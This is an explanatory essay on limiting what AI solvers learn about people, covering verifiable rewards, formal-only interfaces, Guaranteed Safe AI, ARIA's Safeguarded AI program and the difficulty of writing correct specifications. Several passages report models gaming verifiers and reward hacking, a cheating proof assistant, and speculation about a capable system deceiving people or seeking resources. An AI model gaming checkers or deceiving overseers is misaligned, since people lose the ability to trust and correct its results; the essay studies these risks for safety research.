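*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a much smaller trade-off when chat models tried to persuade people. Using reward models raised the chat models' persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

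Theory suggests that a system might also probe people for information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an assistant that shares a person's goals but doesn't know exactly what they are. It proves that if the person picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may need to hide information from her so that her choice reveals her preferences. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. A fan solver rewarded only for airflow and noise has no reason to investigate its users in this way, but one rewarded for satisfying them might, and limits on what they can tell it could make this worse.

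### Replacing the rater with a checker

If people's ratings leak information, a program can supply the reward instead. In the game of Go, the rules determine who won, so a system can improve by playing against itself without anyone rating its moves. In theorem proving, a proof assistant can check whether a proof is valid. Language model developers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with driving the recent progress of reasoning models.

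Mutual information shows what a checker removes. Let *F* stand for facts about the people involved, *S* for the specification together with the checker's rules, *A* for the solver's answer and *R* for the reward. The checker computes *R* from *S* and *A* alone, so

*I*(*F*; *R* | *S*, *A*) = 0.

When a reward depends only on the task, the rules and the answer, anyone who already knows all three learns nothing more about people from it. A human rater's verdict also depends on the rater, so each yes-or-no verdict can provide up to one bit of information about people.

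The equation does not change *S*, which can still describe people, as the fan's noise limit does. With the two-test reward in the programming experiment, *S* itself contained a description of reviewers. The people who write *S* decide which theorems are worth proving and what the checker tests. People also decide when a system is good enough to release, which resembles choosing among finished answers.

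Most current uses of RLVR also start from a language model, so the system already has a human model before any checker scores it. Garrabrant thought that methods similar to self-play might instead teach a system mathematics, and perhaps physics, from scratch. Shah agreed that narrow systems can do excellent technical work without human oversight of their reasoning, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But he expected general scientific reasoning to be far easier to learn from people than to rediscover.

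A system can exploit a checker without knowing anything about people. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east". Some models instead listed each train's direction. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the directions were right. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, took this shortcut, but GPT-4o and other models without that training did not.

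*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the damage directly by training a small model against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt in the background. In every repeated run with one of the flawed checkers, the model ended with a lower true score than a model trained on the exact reward.

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers often train a model to act as one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that a system can game such a model too, and cites evidence that agreement with the truth drops sharply once a reward is no longer mechanically checkable. If the trained model learned from human judgments, it also gives the system information about people that an exact checker would have kept out.

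### What is lost when nobody judges the process

Outcome feedback rewards any method that gets the right result. If a fan solver's simulator miscalculates turbulence near sharp edges, the solver might exploit the error and produce fans that are quiet only in the simulator. An engineer who followed its reasoning could notice this before anyone built the fan. Garrabrant acknowledged that a system that has to find its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, might think in an alien way that people struggle to understand. Shah similarly said that without process feedback, the process "could be wild".

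He considered this tolerable in a system only somewhat smarter than people, because it would know too little about them to deceive them successfully. He was much more worried about a far more capable system. If it had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, start studying the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about people. Process feedback offers some hope of training the system not to pursue this in the first place.

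Programs can supply some process feedback too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* turned written rules of conduct into exact rewards for both results and intermediate steps, and found that rewards for results alone stopped providing a useful signal after a few training steps. Programs can give such rewards only for rules that somebody can state exactly. A proof assistant, for instance, checks each step of a finished proof but not the search that produced it. In the Old Bailey experiment, Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for misleading ones, but another language model had to identify those strategies.

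People could also inspect the solver's reasoning without using their judgments as a reward. The checker would do the scoring, and people would reject a training run only if they found something alarming. Twenty such decisions convey at most 20 bits. Liang and colleagues trained each assistant on 10,000 comparisons, which could have conveyed up to 10,000 bits if people had made them.

By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that it would make this kind of inspection easier. If a solver is supposed to think only about physics, an inspector only has to detect whether it is thinking about people at all. If people oversee its training, it will think about them for legitimate reasons, and the inspector has to distinguish those thoughts from manipulative ones. Garrabrant guessed that 20 years of serious work might make the first test possible, but saw no hope for the second.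 Shah accepted that process feedback might introduce unnecessary risks, but still thought that training with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as a plan that avoided human models.

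## How would a purely formal interface work?

In a formal-only interface, the solver receives only formal specifications and returns only formal answers, so it never has to interpret ordinary language or learn from human ratings. The specifications can still describe people, as the fan's noise limit did.

### Specify, search, check

People write a specification, and the solver searches for an answer. A checker tests each candidate. If a candidate fails, the checker rejects it, perhaps identifying the rule it broke, and the solver can try again. People receive only an answer that has passed. If none arrives, or the accepted answer is useless, they revise the specification.

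In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a specification can be the statement of a theorem. This one concerns the sum of two even numbers:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines, up to `:= by`, are the statement. In words, if *a* and *b* are each twice some whole number, then so is *a* + *b*. The last three lines are the proof. If *m* is half of *a* and *n* is half of *b*, then *m* + *n* is half of *a* + *b*, by the rule that 2(*m* + *n*) = 2*m* + 2*n*.

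With a formal-only interface, people would write the statement and the solver would write the proof. The checker would have to confirm that the proof has no gaps and proves this statement rather than an easier one. The check would not depend on how the solver found the proof. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes this as the foundation of the whole field, because it lets people use an AI's speed without trusting the AI.

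A proof that a program gives the right output also has to cover every input, so requiring one would exclude the faulty programs that passed reviewers' tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, provided the specification defined "right output" correctly.

Constraint problems are another kind of formal task. The following one asks for two whole numbers between 0 and 10:

3*x* + 5*y* = 31 and *x* > *y*.

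Of the 121 possible pairs, only *x* = 7 and *y* = 2 works, and a checker can confirm it by substitution. The problem may have come from someone packing 31 kilograms of flour into 3-kilogram and 5-kilogram bags, but the solver's input doesn't include that information, and the answer would be the same for lengths of pipe. If a problem has no solution, the solver has to prove that instead. For 3*x* + 6*y* = 31 the proof is short, since the left side is always divisible by three and 31 is not.

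### A transit system in numbers

Most useful tasks contain more information about people than these two. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking a powerful AI to design mass transit for a new city. They would first run it on data from a fake city, then on stranger fake data to see whether it still behaved sensibly, and only then on the real city. They don't write the task out formally, but a miniature version with invented numbers shows what a specification would have to include.

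Four districts lie along a straight road to the city center, and each could have a bus stop. The planners list how many people travel to the center each morning and how many of those have no car.

| District | Distance from center (km) | Morning travelers | Travelers without a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 100 | 80 |

**Budget.** A stop costs $2 million and the planners have $5 million, so they can build at most two.

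**Objective.** Walking takes 12 minutes per kilometer and the bus takes 2. Each traveler uses whichever stop gives the shorter journey, and the solver must minimize the total travel time for all 1,000 people. With no further rules, the best plan puts stops in districts 1 and 2, for a total of 12,800 minutes. Travelers from district 4 then walk 2 kilometers, and their journey takes 34 minutes.

The planners decide that nobody should walk more than 1 kilometer. The best plan that meets this limit has stops in districts 1 and 3 and takes 14,800 minutes.

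**Fairness.** They also decide that travelers without a car should not have a longer average journey than travelers as a whole. This rules out the plan to use districts 1 and 3, and the best remaining plan is districts 1 and 4, at 15,200 minutes.

| Stops in districts | Longest walk (km) | Average journey, everyone (min) | Average journey, no car (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 12.8 | 21.5 |
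| 1 and 3 | 1 | 14.8 | 18.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 26.6 | 21.4 |

The solver does not need the names of any of these things. It could receive the four columns of the first table as lists of numbers labeled *i*, *p*, *d* and *n*, together with these lines:

```
x[j] ∈ {0, 1}
s[i] = argmin over j with x[j] = 1 of  12·|p[i] − p[j]| + 2·p[j]
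w[i] = |p[i] − p[s[i]]|
t[i] = 12·w[i] + 2·p[s[i]]

minimize    Σ d[i]·t[i]
subject to  2·Σ x[j] ≤ 5
            w[i] ≤ 1   for every i
            Σ n[i]·t[i] / Σ n[i]  ≤  Σ d[i]·t[i] / Σ d[i]
```

Here *x* records which stops the planners build, *s* is the stop that people from a district use, *w* is their walk and *t* is their total time. The solver returns four digits, each 0 or 1.

A checker can recalculate the times for any proposed plan, and in this example it can also try every alternative to confirm that none is better. A city with 200 possible sites and money for 50 stops has more than 10⁴⁷ combinations, which is too many to try. The planners would have to either ask for any plan with a total time below a stated limit, which is easy to check, or require the solver to prove that no better plan exists.

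### What the numbers reveal

The specification describes people even though it contains no English sentences. The demand figures record where they live and where they go, and a version with figures for each hour would show when they start work. Twelve minutes per kilometer is a human walking pace, and the 1-kilometer limit reflects how far the planners think passengers will walk. Car ownership has no effect on travel times, so its presence in the fairness rule is evidence that the planners care how one group fares compared with the rest.

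How much a solver could do with this depends on what else it has been trained on. A solver trained only on abstract optimization problems would see two values per unit of distance, 12 and 2, and would have no reason to connect them with walking and buses. A large language model would probably recognize a transit problem immediately, even without the labels. The planners can also limit the solver's exposure to real data by training and testing it on invented populations, giving it the real figures only for the final run, and then resetting it. The invented populations would still reflect their authors' ideas about how people live.

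The planners could reveal less by deleting the fairness rule and the figures on car ownership. But the solver would then choose districts 1 and 3, and people without cars would travel almost four minutes longer on average. The solver can take into account only the interests included in the specification, so withholding information about people can leave those people worse off.

### Which tasks fit

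A formal-only interface fits best when success has an exact test, as it does for theorems, constraint problems and some software. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for programs. Off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with machine-checked proofs for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, for 44 percent in a verified form of Rust, and for 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

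For many engineering tasks, including the fan and the bus stops, the only test is a simulator, and an answer that passes is only as trustworthy as the simulation. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to represent was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people, though nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error. Passengers are harder to simulate because they may change their habits when the new stops open. The miniature transit specification leaves this out by treating demand as fixed.

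A purely formal interface is least suited to tasks in which success is a human judgment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, and in borderline cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. A narrower substitute sometimes works. For automated medical research, they suggest limiting how strongly the molecules it finds could cause disease. If the task is to design a casing that patients find pleasant to look at, any adequate substitute would have to describe the patients' taste.

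A single project can include all these kinds of task. Checking whether the hospital's fan fits its opening requires geometry, checking its airflow requires a simulator, and judging its appearance requires somebody's opinion. The builders could send the solver the first two tasks and let people choose among the resulting designs by appearance.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the most ambitious version of this arrangement, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. In the transit example, the travel-time formulas are a crude world model and the walking limit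 is part of a specification.

The world model is the main addition to the simple cycle. A theorem prover can check a proof without knowing anything about the physical world, but proving that an action is harmless requires some model of what the action would cause. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for a world model by how much safety each would provide. The weakest option is no explicit model, followed by a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Stronger options include models that human experts have fully audited and models that follow provably from the laws of physics.

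They expect that many world models will have to include human behavior, and they doubt that anyone can describe it in a way that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of things people might do, without predicting which they will do, and requiring the verifier to prove that the system is safe in every case. For instance, with stops in districts 1 and 4, the outer stop is expected to serve 200 travelers. If demand in each district could be up to 20 percent higher than expected, at most 240 people would use that stop, so buses with room for 250 would be enough. The planners could guarantee enough room within that limit without any theory of why people travel.

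This technique suits a domain-restricted AI because the solver needs only an outer limit on what people do. It becomes less useful as that limit widens. If demand could triple, the same stop would need room for 600. A specification that allowed for everything people might do could rule out every affordable plan.

The rest of the proposal fits less well with keeping information about humans from a solver. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank safety specifications, from none to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". A solver that received such a specification would have an extremely detailed model of humans. A specification lower on the scale uses logical rules containing neural networks that have learned to recognize human concepts. If the solver could query one of those networks repeatedly, it could learn the concepts too. Hand-written rules for limited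 properties, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance between vehicles, would reveal much less about humans.

Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require the solver to be ignorant of people. The proposal makes no assumption about how developers built or contain the AI, since the guarantee is supposed to hold even if nobody understands the system. Its proponents would see that ignorance as an additional precaution.

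### Can anyone model enough of the world?

The main objection is that no adequate formal model exists for most settings where people would want a guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, quotes Andrew Dickson's version of this objection. Dickson argues that any proof will apply only to a severely simplified representation of the world, and that using the proof would also require detailed measurements of the world's current state. In his example, engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance lander's onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land safely on Mars or that a defective transistor would not make the software fail.

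According to the reply, the guarantees do concern a model, but the model only has to be sound, not exact. A model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true. For example, a model that says only that a temperature is below 50 degrees can be sound, and a proof based on it holds for every temperature in that range. Engineers would also compare the running system with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler, safer controller when the two diverged.

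Soundness is still difficult to establish, and small errors accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in a thousand chance of error per step, this lower bound is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. Proponents therefore suggest guarantees for short periods, with a new proof before each extension.

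A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible", and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection is weak because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't. The first is harder to answer because the approach has worked best in fairly simple systems and has taken a lot of labor. Its defenders expect AI to greatly reduce the labor of formal modeling, which is plausible for writing models and proving things about them. It is less clear that AI would help people judge whether a model has left something out.

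Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of seriously endangering humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models of the world must be possible too. This inference seems hasty, because a dangerous system could succeed by reacting to events as they happened, and a model that exists somewhere inside a neural network may be impossible for people to audit. Their stronger point is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible.

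Human psychology is the hardest case. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound model of it, or write a specification that would prevent an AI from exploiting it. The one possible solution the commenter sees is to use such AIs only for tasks where people can formally verify the answers, and the commenter asks what share of economically valuable work that would include. Giving a domain-restricted AI a formal-only interface amounts to the same solution, so the question applies there too.

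### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple designed, set out to test these ideas in practice. The £59 million program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Under the original plan, a "gatekeeper" would check a powerful AI's outputs before they took effect in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's page on the funded work, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 projects on the underlying mathematics. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine more teams would work on applications in safety-critical fields.

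A technical model can depend heavily on people. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, one team interviewed more than 80 professionals who work in them, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the main page of ARIA's program. The resulting models contain those professionals' knowledge and practices, though they may look like pure logistics.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the program that would have given £18 million to a single organization to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although existing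 projects could finish.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a further reason in the revised program plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Under the call for proposals, the first teams were due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. The call also provided for a separate team to attack each system every eight weeks, because a proof cannot rule out an attack that the specification doesn't cover.

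The program has moved from systems that need a simulation of physical and human behavior toward software, where an exact test is often possible, though ARIA did not cite the objection about world models as a reason for the change. Ammann still lists transport routing and energy planning among the later applications, so ARIA has only postponed the harder cases.

The change also matters for domain-restricted AI because ARIA now expects general-purpose AI agents, which already know a great deal about people, to do the searching. ARIA relies on checkers to catch the agents' errors, which leaves people to judge whether the specifications are right. Ammann wants new tools to help with this, including some that elicit what people want and express it formally. An AI that did this work would need to understand the people it was helping, even if the solver did not.

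## What does a formal interface cost its users?

With a formal-only interface, people have to write every specification and read it closely enough to tell whether it is right. A theorem gives some idea of how much they would have to write. Most of the evidence about how long a formal language takes to learn and how often people make mistakes in it comes from small experiments.

### When English stops being shorter

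An ordinary request is short because the speaker can leave things out. Wagner and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears once a task becomes specific enough. In their setup, a user has one output *Y* in mind, such as a picture or a program, but may accept others too. English loses its advantage at the threshold

σ* = *H*(*Y*) + R_formal − Δ_trans.

Each term is a number of bits:

- *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before the user says anything.
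- R_formal is redundancy, the average number of bits that a formal description uses beyond *H*(*Y*).
- Δ_trans is the translation gap, the extra length that comes from describing one subject in a language built for every subject. Most bananas in pictures are yellow, for example, but people rarely write "yellow banana", so English is poorly matched to describing pictures of bananas. The gap is a standard measure of this mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
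- σ* is a value of σ, the specificity of the task. This is the least information that a result must share with *Y* to be almost certainly acceptable. It is zero if any output will do, and equals *H*(*Y*) if only *Y* itself will.

A formal description specifies every detail, so its average length is *H*(*Y*) + R_formal even if the user cares about very few of them. An English description has to convey only σ bits, but the translation gap adds to its length, which is therefore at least σ + Δ_trans. The threshold is the value of σ that makes these two lengths equal.

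Suppose the entropy is 1,000 bits, the redundancy 200 and the translation gap 500. The threshold is then 700 bits.

| Specificity of the task (bits) | Formal description (bits) | English description (bits) | Can English be shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,200 | at least 800 | Possibly |
| 700 | 1,200 | at least 1,200 | No |
| 900 | 1,200 | at least 1,400 | No |

English is only "possibly" shorter in the first row because real sentences contain redundancy and users often have to rephrase them. Wagner and colleagues cite a study of the image generator Midjourney in which people's prompts grew longer and more complex as they kept trying.

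The threshold matters only if the redundancy is smaller than the translation gap. With a redundancy of 600 bits, the threshold would be 1,100 bits, which is more than any task in the example can require. The proof also adds the whole gap to the number of bits needed in English, however little the user says. If any output is acceptable, the user could say nothing, yet the formula still gives a minimum of 500 bits. If the gap instead grew in proportion to σ, the threshold in the example would be 800 bits.

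The main difficulty in applying Wagner and colleagues' theorem to domain-restricted AI is that it treats the output format as the formal language. For a fan, the output format is the geometry file, so the theorem compares describing a fan in English with drawing it, and anyone who could draw it wouldn't need the solver. A formal specification, by contrast, states only the properties the fan must have, such as limits on airflow, diameter and noise, which fit on one line. It can leave as much open as an English sentence does, and may well be shorter.

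The theorem also counts only the length of a description. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that learning a formal language and thinking in it take effort, which may raise the threshold, but they expect a threshold will still exist. Whether it does depends on who is writing. In the example, effort equivalent to more than 300 extra bits per request would push the threshold beyond any possible task. A specialist who writes specifications every week can spread the effort of learning over hundreds of requests, while a nurse with one request would have to learn the language just for that.

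### Can people read a specification?

Many specifications describe behavior over time, so researchers have often tested people on temporal logics, which add operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles measurements and deadlines. For example, a robot might have to stay more than one square away from its opponents for 30 steps and reach a flag at some point during that time:

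```
G[0,30](distance > 1)  ∧  F[0,30](at_flag)
```

Here G means "always" and F means "eventually".

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether 62 adults could tell if rules written in signal temporal logic (STL) guaranteed a win in a simple grid game of capture the flag. Thirteen of them were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving things about them. Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing one of three answers: the rules guarantee a win, they allow a loss, or no route can satisfy them. On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50 percent.

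Participants tended to approve the rules they reviewed, so they were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people may have stopped looking after finding one winning route, although correct rules had to exclude every losing route. This habit is worrying in a reviewer, whose job is to find the specifications that permit something bad.

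The difficulty went beyond unfamiliar symbols. The rules appeared in some cases as indented English text and in others as a decision tree, but neither format significantly improved accuracy, even though participants preferred the text. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic as understandable to people, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

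A follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples would improve people's judgment. Each of 55 participants judged ten specifications. Some had to produce three winning routes that obeyed a specification before approving it, or a losing route that obeyed it before rejecting it. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Participants who produced no routes scored 62 percent, those who produced routes scored 66 percent, and those who also had a program check that their routes obeyed the rules scored 67 percent. These differences were not statistically significant.

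Most participants in both experiments were members of the public who had just learned the notation, so engineers who work with one type of specification every day would probably do better. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study of students taking a course on Z, an older specification language based on set theory. The students correctly interpreted its symbols 89 percent of the time, but incomplete descriptions of operations only 63 percent. They also cite work that found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training.

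### Can people write one?

Writing appears to be harder than reading. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), which is simpler than STL because it has no measurements or deadlines. They began the study after attending a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. They asked students in an applied logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate short statements from English to LTL and from LTL to English.

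| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In LTL, a rule without a time operator applies only to the first moment. Without "always", any fan that starts with a clean filter satisfies the rule "if the filter is clogged, the alarm sounds", even if its alarm never works. A human listener would understand that the rule applies throughout. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon (2025) connects mistakes in LTL to meanings that ordinary words imply but don't state.

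Some people added an operator instead. A common error was to write "(always red) until (not red)" about a light. A light that starts red can never satisfy this, because it would have to stay red forever and also stop being red. The students could check the grammar of their formulas, but the survey didn't let them use software to explore what the formulas meant. Such software might have caught some of these errors.

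Longer specifications require substantial training. Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, studied final-term computer science undergraduates who had received about 21 hours of teaching over seven weeks in the B-method, another specification language. The students had up to two hours to turn an English description of some software into a specification. Their instructors' marks for correctness averaged 78 percent for six students in 2023 and 73 percent for ten students in 2024. This training, on top of most of a computer science degree, was enough to produce mostly correct specifications, but a checker would strictly enforce the remaining errors too.

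The labor can also be close to zero if somebody has already written the specification. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* contrasts a "warehouse of math grads" writing theorems with running the borrow checker, part of the compiler for the programming language Rust. The borrow checker can guarantee that a program will not cause memory errors, without programmers ever writing that property down. Engineers could similarly reuse a standard specification for hospital fans, changing only a few numbers. They would have to write something new only when a customer wanted something the standard left out.

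### Requests that nobody makes

If only specialists can state tasks, everyone else needs a specialist's help. Siu and colleagues doubt that a meaningful number of robot users will ever have experience with formal specifications. In the hospital, the ward manager knows which noises wake patients, but an engineer would have to write the noise limit. If the engineer never asks about the hum at low speed, the specification won't cover it, and the manager can't read the formula to spot the omission.

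Paying a specialist also favors large customers. If a new specification cost a hypothetical $3,000, a hospital chain buying 1,000 fans would pay an extra $3 per fan. A clinic buying two would pay an extra $1,500 per fan, so it would probably settle for a standard model. The solver would mostly receive requests from organizations that buy in bulk or ask for similar things repeatedly.

Other requests, such as one for a less threatening casing, would be lost because the formal language couldn't express them. People who discover what they want only by seeing results would have to revise the specification after every attempt, so they might give up early. People may also wrongly assume that the language can't express what they want. In the first two surveys by Greenman and colleagues, respondents answered seven times that LTL could not express a statement, and they were wrong each time.

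Requests that people never make leave no record, so they are hard to count. The newsletter *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, written by an expert in the specification language TLA+, reports that 4 percent of the TLA+ specifications on the code-sharing site GitHub now contain the word "Claude", the name of Anthropic's AI model. The expert takes this as a sign that people had always been interested but lacked the skills. But some of these specifications may come from specialists who would have written them anyway, so the figure is weak evidence of unmet demand.

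Simplifying a formal interface can make it usable by more people. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a restricted interface to build formal queries about how an AI agent drove among other cars. Most could choose suitable queries and understand the results, and they improved with practice. However, some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored constraints they didn't understand. Such an interface, like the fixed fields for airflow, diameter and noise, works only for requests its designers anticipated.

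### How much does AI assistance help?

Farchi (2026), a researcher at IBM, argues in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* that AI removes much of the effort of formal specification. He described a bank's money transfers in English with some mathematical notation, then had ChatGPT look for ambiguities, prove that transfers never change the total amount of money, and write a Python simulation. When he added transfers scheduled for a later date, the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the property to be proved stayed the same and its proof barely changed. Someone reviewing the specification therefore had much less new material to check than someone reviewing the code.

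ChatGPT also wrote a version in Z. Farchi intends it for internal use, so that people can keep working with the English and mathematics. When he reviewed it, he found that it let a transfer name one user as the source but take money from another user's account. The proof could not have revealed this, because such a transfer doesn't change the total amount of money in the bank.

Farchi corrected that omission, but the published Z specification also doesn't require the two accounts in a transfer to be different. If someone transfers money from an account to itself, the rule for successful transfers gives that account two different new balances, which is impossible. The rule for failed transfers covers only insufficient funds, so the specification doesn't determine what should happen. An engineer could fix this with one extra condition, but would first have to notice the problem.

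The case study shows that a specialist can produce a specification this way, but it doesn't show how much labor AI saves. Farchi reports lines of code rather than hours, had no comparison group, and judged the results himself. He also found that ChatGPT sometimes silently dropped parts of specifications longer than a few pages.

Comparisons with and without AI have given mixed results. When Capozucca and colleagues gave their students a second exercise and allowed ChatGPT, average marks fell from 78 to 60 percent in 2023 and from 73 to 71 percent in 2024. Students who relied less on ChatGPT tended to do better. All the students used ChatGPT on the second exercise, so marks may also have fallen because that exercise was harder. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, both far behind current models. The smaller drop in 2024 may be due to the better model.

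A newer paper, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), found a large benefit from using an AI assistant. Seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny each worked on six small programs, such as one that finds the smallest number in a list, adding specifications and any hints the verifier needed to complete a proof. They succeeded on 85.7 percent of tasks with the assistant and 42.1 percent without it, and their average time was 6.2 minutes with it and 11.1 minutes without. Some of the time saved came from not having to write proof hints, which a solver would have to supply anyway under a formal-only interface.

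The researchers had also written tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so the students didn't have to judge whether the AI had captured what somebody wanted. For a new request, someone would have to write those tests first. This is often easier than writing a specification because each test covers one concrete case, but whoever writes them still has to think of the right cases. The researchers recommend manually inspecting the AI's solutions as well, because it can cheat, for instance by telling the verifier to assume something it should have proved.

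AI assistance therefore saves more labor in writing than in checking. People who can't write a specification will often struggle to tell whether an AI has written the right one, and experiments on reading STL suggest that they will approve too readily. The TLA+ expert, who had earlier called AI a "specification force multiplier", considers the specifications that beginners produce with it poor. Experience helps, but favorable opinions from experienced people don't prove that a specification is accurate. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs rated AI-written specifications favorably for how well they captured what the programs should do. However, in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, experienced participants were just as confident about their wrong answers.

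Better tools could make checking easier. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports early evidence that developers catch more bugs when they work out a specification interactively with an AI. That AI would have to be separate from the solver. Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose among several specifications and showing them examples of the behavior each one allows. This might help the ward manager, who can't interpret a noise limit but could listen to recordings of three fans and say which would keep patients awake. Her answer would cover the hum and the rattle only if the recordings included each fan at low speed and after a month of wear.

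## What happens when the formal statement is not what people meant?

A checker can confirm that an answer meets a specification, but it can't confirm that the specification describes what its author wanted. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal specification requires and what its author meant. A person who receives an odd request can ask about it or guess what the requester meant, but a solver behind a formal-only interface has only the specification.

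### What a checker guarantees

Comparator, a proof checker from the organization that develops Lean, shows how much a good checker can rule out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used it to test AI systems on 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures. Comparator checks each submission against a trusted copy of the statement. The submission must prove exactly that statement, leave every definition the statement depends on unchanged, and assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator also replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks individual steps, so code hidden in the submission can't turn off the checking.

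A solver therefore can't succeed by redefining "prime" or by proving a similar-looking theorem. But these precautions don't check the trusted copy itself. If someone forgot a condition when writing it, Comparator will accept a proof of the statement without that condition.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What the author meant | What the author wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | List everything two lists have in common | Every item in the answer appears in both lists, with no repeats | The empty list passes |
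| Wrong definition | Polynomials with only odd coefficients, such as *x* + 1 | Every coefficient is odd, including the zeros beyond the highest power | No polynomial qualifies |
| Contradictory assumptions | A fact about numbers above 3 and below 5 | A fact about numbers below 3 and above 5 | Any claim has a valid proof |
| Trivial edge case | Find positive whole numbers with *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ | Find natural numbers, which in Lean include 0 | 0, 1 and 1 pass |
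| Inaccurate model | A machine's counter goes up whenever it adds 1 | For whole numbers, *n* + 1 is greater than *n* | The proof is correct, but an 8-bit counter goes from 255 to 0 |

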